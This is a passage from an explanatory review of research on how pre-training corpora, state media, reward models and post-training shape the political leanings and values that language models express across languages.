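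Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching pages share passages with a state article without reprinting it, and many probably repeat official phrases that circulate widely in China. A page can also quote such a phrase to criticise it. The match rate therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread, but not how many pages support the government.

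### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training text, so in Study 2 the researchers looked for traces of it in the companies' models. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage it was trained on, especially one that appeared many times. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and took its most likely continuation. They counted a phrase as memorised if they could turn the model's ending into the real one by changing fewer than 40% of the characters.

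Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet) completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. With a stricter limit of 20%, about half of the completions still counted.

A model might complete a stock phrase correctly without having been trained on the article it came from. To test this, the researchers searched part of CulturaX for every continuation of each ten-word opening. Only 6% of the openings from state phrases had a single continuation, compared with 44% of those from ordinary web text. The state phrases should therefore have been harder to complete, although the ordinary openings were also much more common in the sample.

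Official phrases appear on many sites, so completing one doesn't prove that a model learned from the news articles themselves. The researchers also tried three-sentence passages, chosen at random from scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models completed 37 different passages. Some are still formulaic, such as Xi's condolences after an airliner caught fire in Moscow, which four of the five models could finish. Others are harder to explain as guesses, such as a report of a 2015 interest-rate cut, which three models finished with the correct new rates for loans and deposits.

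Study 2 makes it very likely that commercial models' training data included state-coordinated text. It doesn't measure whether this text changed the opinions the models express, because a model can reproduce a slogan without expressing agreement with it.

### Training a model on scripted news

Study 3 tested for an effect on opinions with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. The researchers continued the pre-training of three copies, each on a different Chinese corpus:

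- scripted news
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- web text from CulturaX that had little or no overlap with the state articles, matched by length

They then fine-tuned the original model and every copy on the same set of mostly English instructions and answers. They asked each model, in Chinese, 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answer or the original's was more favourable to China.

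After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the total was at most 3.3 million tokens. The other two corpora also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on other state news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

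Because the two news corpora cover similar subjects, neither the Chinese language nor the choice of topics easily explains the difference between them. General sentiment in Chinese text seems to explain part of the total effect, since ordinary web text moved the model in the same direction. But much of that text comes from a web that the state censors, so it isn't a neutral baseline and may lack criticism even where it contains no state wording.

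The 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer separately, scripted news again had the largest effect.

The change also carried over to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, in line with how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less. This pattern would be expected if a model attaches associations to tokens and uses the same tokens in several languages.

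One of the paper's referees objected that commercial models learn from a vast mixture of sources, whereas this model trained almost entirely on propaganda. The state news also came last in training, when it probably had more influence than earlier text. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. In one of their checks, the effect shrank when they translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, which matters because commercial assistants probably receive some post-training in Chinese. Repeating the main experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

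### The same question in Chinese and English

If state news mainly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model should answer more favorably about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In Study 4, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared the answers. One answer in each pair was translated so that both were in the same language, and the assistants couldn't tell which question had been in Chinese.

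The answer to the question asked in Chinese was judged more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time when it was about another country. The second figure is close to chance, which counts against the idea that GPT-3.5 is simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

Results varied among the other countries in that average, though. In a larger audit with LLM judges, answers to questions in Chinese also tended to favour Russia and North Korea, by up to 77.8% depending on the model. Answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. Chinese state media often defends other authoritarian governments, so this result fits the state-media explanation better than one based only on national pride.

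The audit also found a larger gap in larger models. Answers to questions about China were more favourable when the question was asked in Chinese in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Correcting the judges' verdicts with a sample of human labels barely changed these estimates.

Some of the researchers' questions were blunt, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, so in Study 5 they used questions from real people that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Answers were again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat open with a prompt about Chinese politics. They read 98 of these prompts. In 46, users asked ChatGPT to write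 something, such as a school essay, and in 29 they asked for information or an opinion.

Neither study can identify the cause of the language gap. People in China may write warmly about their country without instruction from the state. Censors may remove criticism, which is a different form of state control from scripting news. Developers may also post-train their models differently in each language. Post-training deserves particular attention because Bladon and Bent found no significant preference for China in Qwen 2.5's base model, but a strong one after post-training.

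A comparison with a Chinese chatbot also suggests that web text is only one influence. GPT-4o rated DeepSeek-R1's answers as more favourable to China than its own for 99% of the prompts, in both English and Chinese. DeepSeek-R1's developer is subject to Chinese regulation, which can affect a model at every stage of its training.

### Thirty-seven countries compared

China could be a special case, so in Study 6 the researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. They asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in its main language and in English, using about 134 prompts per country. They measured media freedom with the World Press Freedom Index.

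The less free a country's media, the more often the models' answers were more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. For the countries with the freest media, the Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the GPT models' answers were sometimes less favourable in the local language.

English-language writers may be especially hostile to governments that restrict the press, which would produce the same pattern without state media. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using Spanish, and then Chinese, in place of English. The pattern remained, except for Claude 3 Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese. The researchers also asked the models about the United States and China in all 37 languages. Those answers generally didn't become more favourable as local media freedom fell, so the models weren't just more positive about every country in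 certain languages.

The relationship is a correlation across 37 countries, only ten of which fall into the two least free categories. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and more democratic, and their languages may have more text online, any of which could explain part of the pattern. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because competing newspapers often print negative news to meet reader demand, so criticism in free countries could matter as much as praise in unfree ones. Differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging them.

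Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. The argument is strongest for China, where Study 3 provides experimental evidence. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment for the other 37 countries.

### Repetition, fixed phrasing and language

The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

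When state news is repeated in training data, the state's wording makes up a larger share of the text that follows a given context, and models are more likely to memorise it. CulturaX was filtered to remove duplicate documents, but this doesn't remove pages that copy only a few paragraphs of a state article. Censorship increases the state's share further by removing other text that would have followed the same context.

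Consistent phrasing matters because a model predicts particular words rather than general opinions. As with the "Yes" and "No" answers in the earlier example of greedy decoding, a model can produce an official sentence that a minority of texts repeat, even if most texts contradict it in many different wordings.

The language of a question matters because it is part of the context a model responds to. For example, a government might publish 4,000 pages about itself in the local language and another 4,000 in English. If there are 10,000 pages on the subject in the local language and 100,000 in English, the government supplies 40% of the local-language pages but only 4% of the English ones. Its pages would then have ten times the weight when someone asks in the local language. About 71% of the world's Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so Chinese only just meets the researchers' standard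 for a language spoken mainly in one country.

The researchers tested the role of language separately, using childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries. Health ministries publish these in standard wording, but the subject has little to do with praise for a government. The researchers asked models in each country's main language at what age a child should receive a given dose. When the official answer differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's answer an estimated 8% of the time if the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time if it had 98%.

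Even so, the models gave the American age in 51% to 69% of cases where the country's schedule listed a different one. A national institution can have more influence in a language of its own and still have less effect than the much larger volume of English text.

### Newer models

Most of the commercial models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them. Waight and colleagues repeated Studies 2, 4 and 6 on the newest models available when the paper came out. They report that the earlier findings held, and present the results on an interactive website. This makes it less likely that the language gap was specific to early chatbots, but it doesn't show what causes the gap, since the training text of the newer models is also secret.

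If a developer had its chatbot translate every question into English before answering, the gap between languages would disappear, but state text could still affect the answers. The researchers also warn that governments now have a reason to publish text to try to influence models.

### State media in 114 languages

Waight and colleagues directly examined the training text of only one language. In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues published a much wider survey. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora that also draw on Common Crawl. It identified the articles by web address, using a database of state-run and state-funded outlets.

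Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they label each outlet as independent or controlled. The last column below is the state media share multiplied by the proportion of it that comes from controlled outlets.

| Language | Share of all pages from state media | Share of all pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
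| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 3.6% |

State media supplies a much smaller share in languages with more text online, at 3.4% for Turkish, 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. In English, the share varied between about 0.2% and 0.6% across crawls.

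The figure for Chinese is compatible with the 1.64% in CulturaX because the two were counted differently. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. Study 1 counted shared wording on any site, and most of its matches were on sites outside the government and the news media. The table's percentages could therefore greatly understate how much state wording each language's data contains. They could also overstate the amount of political content, because they include the outlets' sports reports and weather forecasts.

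Comparing the shares in the table with models' answers across languages would test the explanation behind Study 6, but nobody has done this yet. If the volume of controlled news matters, models should favour governments most in languages such as Serbian and Kazakh, where controlled outlets supply a large share of the text, and should not favour them in Norwegian, where the state media is independent.

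In English, the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets also rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers link the latest jump to publishers blocking web crawlers, because pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of their former number while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. They applied the outlets' 2025 labels to every year, which exaggerates the rise somewhat. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the period.

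Chatbots that search the web can also take in state media while they are answering. Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles, then asked them which country various disputed territories belong to. The answers differed more between languages when the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in than when they came from all the countries claiming the territory. The differences were largest with articles in English, which governments aim at foreign readers. A gap between a chatbot's answers in two languages could come from its search results as well as its training text, so audits need to test the chatbot with search switched off.

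## What reward models and later training do to inherited values

People mostly use assistants, which developers train extensively after pre-training, so a leaning in a base model affects users only if it survives that training. Much of this training relies on a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that score well.

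Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model too, so pre-training can influence an assistant both through the assistant's own probabilities and through the reward model's scores.

### Reward training with a penalty

A language model trained only for high scores can end up writing odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training looks for the probabilities *π* that maximise

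$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where *r(x,y)* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the KL divergence measures how far the new model is from the base model. A larger *β* makes the penalty weaker. As Christian and colleagues set out in their 2026 study, exactly one distribution solves this problem:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

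The term *Z_x* only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two answers, so the new odds between them are the old odds times a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards.

Suppose one base model gives odds of "love" to "freedom" of 1:3, and another gives 3:1. The reward model scores "love" 0.693 higher than "freedom", and *β* is 1. Training then multiplies each model's odds by e^0.693 ≈ 2, so they become 2:3 in the first model and 6:1 in the second. Both models have moved towards "love", but the first still prefers "freedom", and the second model's odds are still nine times the first's.

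A strong enough reward can make this gap hard for users to notice. If "love" and "freedom" are the only possible answers, a reward that doubles the odds of "love" raises its share from 25% to 40% in the first model and from 75% to 86% in the second. A reward that multiplies the odds by 100 raises the shares to 97% and 99.7%, although the odds still differ ninefold.

Real training only approximates the formula, and the example gives both models the same reward. If each developer built its reward model from its own base model, the scores could differ too. A reward that doubled the odds of "freedom" for the first model and of "love" for the second would produce odds of 1:6 and 6:1, a 36-fold gap.

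### Common words get higher scores

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced the method of scoring every token in a vocabulary and applied it to ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They asked for the greatest thing ever, the best and the worst, and checked whether more common English words scored higher. The table shows how many reward models had a statistically significant effect in that direction.

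| Question | Common words score higher | Same, after accounting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Best thing ever" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Pleasant words are more common in English than unpleasant ones, so a reward model that prefers pleasant answers to the "best" question will seem to favour common words. This explains most of the effect on that question, but it can't explain the effect on the "worst" question, where unpleasant words are the better answers. Reward models therefore do seem to have some preference for common words, but it is much less general than the first column suggests.

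The researchers compare the reward models' preference for common words to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like something more the more often they have encountered it. They find the result surprising because a reward model is supposed to score answers on quality, regardless of how common their words are. They suspect that frequency information from the base model carries over into the scores. The comparison is loose because psychologists can vary how often a person sees a picture, whereas this study took its frequencies from a reference list of English words and didn't vary or count what the models had processed.

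Human raters are another possible source. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour text that is familiar and predictable, and that their ratings pass this preference on. To test the idea, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as

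$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

plus a noise term, where *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness. They estimated *α* at 0.57 with one base model's probabilities and 0.65 with another's. Putting this reward into the formula for the new model gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\;e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

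If *αβ* were 1 and the reward followed each base model's own probabilities, training would square them, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5. One model's odds of 1:3 would become 1:9 and the other's odds of 3:1 would become 9:1, so the ninefold gap between them would grow to 81-fold even if "love" and "freedom" were equally useful answers. If both models instead learned from the same raters, who share one idea of what sounds typical, the extra reward would be the same for both and the gap would stay ninefold.

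Familiarity explains only a small part of most scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour text that is especially predictable to particular language models, such as members of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. This predictability was associated with about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and between 4% and 16% for individual models. Rare words can also score very well. One Gemma-based reward model ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a complex life, just below "love".

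The lowest-ranked answers show an interpersonal bias. In the 2025 study, one reward model gave "blacks" one of its lowest scores as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, and another did the same with "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the answers that raters reject as unsafe, so the reward model learns to penalise the names themselves. If so, the bias may have arisen without any hostile intent among the raters.

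### Agency, communion and moral foundations

The same ten reward models also differ by base model. On its own, the choice between Gemma and Llama accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens. Most of this effect disappeared when the analysis also included each model's rank on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The two influences are hard to separate with ten models, since the three highest-ranked were all built on Gemma.

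To look for a more specific difference, Christian and colleagues' 2026 study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and sorted the answers with the dictionaries of agency and communion words. On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, as they should if they reflect values.

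The effect size, Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was between 0.40 and 0.43. If ranks followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 would mean that a randomly chosen rank from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both groups of models had more communion tokens than agency tokens among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was smaller in the Llama-based models. They averaged 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion tokens and no agency tokens.

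The researchers repeated the comparison with a dictionary based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds. The table shows which group of reward models ranked the words higher.

| Moral foundation | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No significant difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
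| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

Only care reverses in the way that agency and communion do. Llama-based models rank words such as "obedience" and "tradition" higher as answers to both kinds of question. A general tendency to score those words highly, whatever the question, would explain this better than valuing authority would. The results for loyalty and sanctity have the same problem, so the evidence for inherited values is good for agency, communion and care but weak for the rest.

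Model size could also be involved. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

To find where the difference begins, the researchers compared the log-probabilities of 82 agency and communion nouns in two models of similar size, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each noun is a single token in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pre-trained both showed the same split as the reward models.

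They also turned the reward formula round. If any model can count as the result of reward training on another, the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 is

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

This reward is noisy for improbable tokens. A fragment of computer code whose probability is one in a billion in the first model and one in a million in the second has a log ratio of 6.9, though neither model would ever give it as an answer. The researchers therefore weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, *p* and *q*:

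$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\ln q-\ln p)$$

On this measure, a word with a probability of 10% in one model and 40% in the other scores 0.35, and the code fragment scores almost zero. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure ranked all ten at the top.

In the comparison going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token and "Love" was the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. Model size is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the reward models.

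### How much preference data closes the gap

The reward models on RewardBench came from several developers with different methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of the two small models and used the same preference data and settings for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback.

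The gap between the two reward models narrowed over roughly the first third of training on Skywork and then stayed the same. The data moved both models towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

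The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. It took about 100,000 comparisons for the Llama- and Gemma-based models to roughly converge. This is consistent with the formula in which a ninefold gap never closes, because that formula describes an assistant trained with a penalty for leaving its starting point, and these reward models were trained without one.

Two results suggest that 100,000 isn't a general threshold:

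- Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma. Their distance from the Llama-based models remained at the largest amount of data, and on Skywork it seemed to grow during training.
- A pair of reward models from another developer still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

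The researchers used the same light form of fine-tuning as the film-review experiment, and heavier training might close the gap sooner.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied politeness by giving models scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a bad cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model had to choose the expert's reply from eight phrases such as "not amazing". The researchers used its choices to estimate how much weight it gave to conveying the truth, being kind, and seeming to strike a particular balance between the two.

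Murthy and colleagues followed these weights through eight training runs, covering every combination of two starting models (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1), two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. At the end, they seemed to depend more on the starting model than on the dataset or the method. But the starting models were already instruction-tuned, so their influence could come from the companies' post-training as well as from pre-training.

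### From a base model to its corpus

We can't tell from a difference between two base models which corpus frequencies produced it, or whether frequencies produced it at all. Google and Meta haven't published the corpora of Gemma and Llama, so outsiders can't count how often "freedom" appears in either, or how often it follows talk of what matters most in life. The two families also differ in vocabulary, design and training procedure, any of which could contribute to the difference.

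Chance is a less likely explanation. Ten Pythia models trained on the same corpus differed considerably in individual stereotypes, but a chance difference between Gemma and Llama would probably not appear in all 21 pairings. The pairings aren't 21 independent tests, though, because models in one family are likely to share much of their data and training method.

Open corpora allow a more direct test. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often people, places and other things appear in OLMo's training corpus, and compares the counts with models' judgements of how popular each one is. The judgements matched the counts more closely than they matched popularity on Wikipedia, especially when a model had to choose the more popular of two. The match was strongest in larger models. But popularity is itself a kind of frequency, so a link to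 counts is less surprising here than it would be in a choice between love and freedom.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations

Other studies find that later training can change a model's values quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and measured their stances throughout post-training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these ratings and agreed with 92%.

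Supervised fine-tuning used either WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model. Neither is meant to teach political views. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15. Qwen 3 4B's answers shifted in the same directions.

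The datasets contain the same tendencies. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. A frequency account would predict this, but the frequencies that matter here are those in the fine-tuning data.

The researchers then applied three methods of preference optimisation. PPO uses a separate reward model and a penalty for diverging from the starting model. DPO learns directly from pairs of answers but also compares the model with its starting point. SimPO omits that comparison and stops widening the gap once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

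| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That description fits DPO's effect on support, but the 0.27 for SimPO is well above the 0.15 that they treat as a clear effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca. It is safer to say that preference optimisation usually changed stances less than fine-tuning on WildChat did.

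They argue that this happens because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets differ mostly in style and length, and take much the same position. To test this, they had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then always marked the same side as preferred. When supportive answers were preferred, DPO shifted Llama 3 3B towards supporting immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which didn't become its main stance.

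The researchers attribute PPO's result to its penalty, and the model did move further when they weakened that penalty. This fits the formula, in which a strong penalty keeps the new odds close to the old ones. But the penalty may not be the only reason, because PPO had raised support for immigration by 0.11 on ordinary preference data, which contained much less disagreement about values.

### Mixing the answers of two groups

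WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides their stances. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. Liu, Xu and colleagues took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They reworded half of the questions 25 times each for training and kept the other half for testing only. They varied the share of training examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, leaving the questions unchanged.

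The researchers trained base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families in five ways. All began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with DPO, GRPO or both. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to a question and learns from those that score above the average of the eight. The agreement score is the number of answers that match the first of two groups, divided by the number that match either group. Amplification is how much further this score lies from an even split than the training mix does. If 70% of the examples are Democratic and the model's agreement with Democrats is 84%, amplification is 14 points.

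These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B on the party questions:

| Training | Amplification, questions in training | Amplification, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +13.8 | −4.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 |

On questions outside the training data, models still moved towards the majority, but less far than the mix did, so a negative number doesn't mean the model resisted the training.

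The positive numbers come partly from how Liu and colleagues measured amplification. They counted each model's most probable option, as greedy decoding does, so a model that matched the same mix exactly on every question would have an average amplification of 25 points. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most of all after fine-tuning alone, but it didn't disappear. Amplification largely vanished when they trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering.

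They next tried to remove a preference that a model had already learned. They started with 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix of answers brought every version to an even split. But DPO on a balanced mix left the versions close to where they had started, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split.

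Training that combined DPO and GRPO often failed, whatever the mix. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions never reached an even split. A likely cause is that a confident model gives the same answer all eight times, so no answer scores above the average and the model has little to learn from. The penalty can't be the cause, because GRPO ran without it.

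An old preference can also leave traces after a new one has replaced it. In the three-stage training, some Llama versions first learned to side with Republicans and ended up siding with Democrats. The agreement score alone would not have distinguished them from versions that had sided with Democrats from the start, but further fine-tuning on Republican answers reversed 83% of their Democratic answers, compared with 28% for the other versions.

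Preferences passed between models even through text without opinions. The researchers had one-sided models answer 5,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge or the meaning of sentences, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller model moved towards its teacher's side. Someone counting political words or arguments in that text would have predicted no change.

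### When inherited leanings persist

The two groups of findings come from different comparisons, which makes them easier to reconcile. Christian and colleagues compare models that have different origins but the same later training, while Bhatia and colleagues mainly compare a model with its own earlier state. In the example with "love" and "freedom", both models changed but the gap between them remained, so a large change during post-training doesn't show that the base model has stopped mattering.

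Later training overrides a leaning most reliably when it demonstrates answers on the same subject and most of those answers take one position. Supervised fine-tuning on such answers worked within a few thousand examples in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Inherited leanings persist more when developers use preference comparisons between answers that express nearly the same values, strongly penalize departures from the starting model, or have relatively few comparisons. They should also persist more on subjects that the later data doesn't cover, since the mix of answers had a weaker effect on questions outside the training set.

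OLMo 3's fine-tuning data leans the same way politically as its pre-training corpus, so a left-leaning answer from the assistant could come from either. Separating the two would require testing base models before and after identical post-training, and neither of the two studies in which values shifted most did this. Bhatia and colleagues did not examine pre-training. Liu and colleagues had no usable starting stances to compare, because their base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions.

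Stereotypes may be harder to change than political stances. Overall stereotype scores hardly changed when training turned OLMo 2 1B into an assistant, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, scores on three tests of social bias didn't consistently change with political, educational or religious preferences. But the experiment's training examples were survey answers about public issues and personal beliefs, which weren't designed to change how a model describes people.

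## Leanings of chatbots in use that frequency does and does not explain

Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial chatbot's answers, not its training text. They can't trace a leaning to its source from those answers, but they can check whether the answers fit the predictions of a frequency account. If a chatbot's opinions come from its training text, it should favour views that are common in online writing, answer differently when asked in a language whose writers take a different view, and treat two kinds of people differently only where texts about them differ.

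### Whose opinions models matched in 2023

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research, a polling organisation, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. For a question with *N* ordered options, they scored the match between a model and a group of people as

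$$1-\frac{W(D_{\text{model}},D_{\text{group}})}{N-1}$$

The Wasserstein distance *W* measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. If 70% of a group choose A on a question with two options, a model that gives A a probability of 70% scores 1. A model that gives A 100% scores 0.7, lower than the 0.8 for a model that gives each option 50%.

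The base models matched moderates and people on low incomes best. OpenAI's two newest models, which had further training to follow instructions and human preferences, matched liberals and people on high incomes best. The table compares one of these two models with an OpenAI base model.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
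| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model, text-davinci-003, matches every group worse than the base model does, including liberals. It seems liberal because it matches liberals better than it matches other groups. One reason for the lower scores is that it typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option. It did this for approval of President Biden, for example, and no large group of people agrees that closely. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with each group's most common answers instead of the full spread, it came close to liberals and moderates.

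Pre-training alone would not produce such certainty, since it penalises overstating how common a majority view is. Later training must have made the answers more certain, and it probably changed their direction too. But it doesn't always do so, since AI21's tuned model resembled the base models.

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resembled one another because they all learned from similar pools of internet writers. Alternatively, a base model that handles multiple-choice questions badly may spread its probability over the options, and so best match whichever group is most divided. That could favour moderates regardless of what the corpus contains.

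The leanings also varied by subject. Even text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on topics such as religion. This fits a frequency account, because the balance of opinion in a corpus also varies by issue.

### Testing models in other languages

In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to eight newer models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They replaced the test's secret formula with their own scoring, which runs from −1 (left or libertarian) to 1 (right or authoritarian). All eight models scored as left-wing on economics (−0.57 to −0.92) and libertarian on social questions (−0.25 to −0.81).

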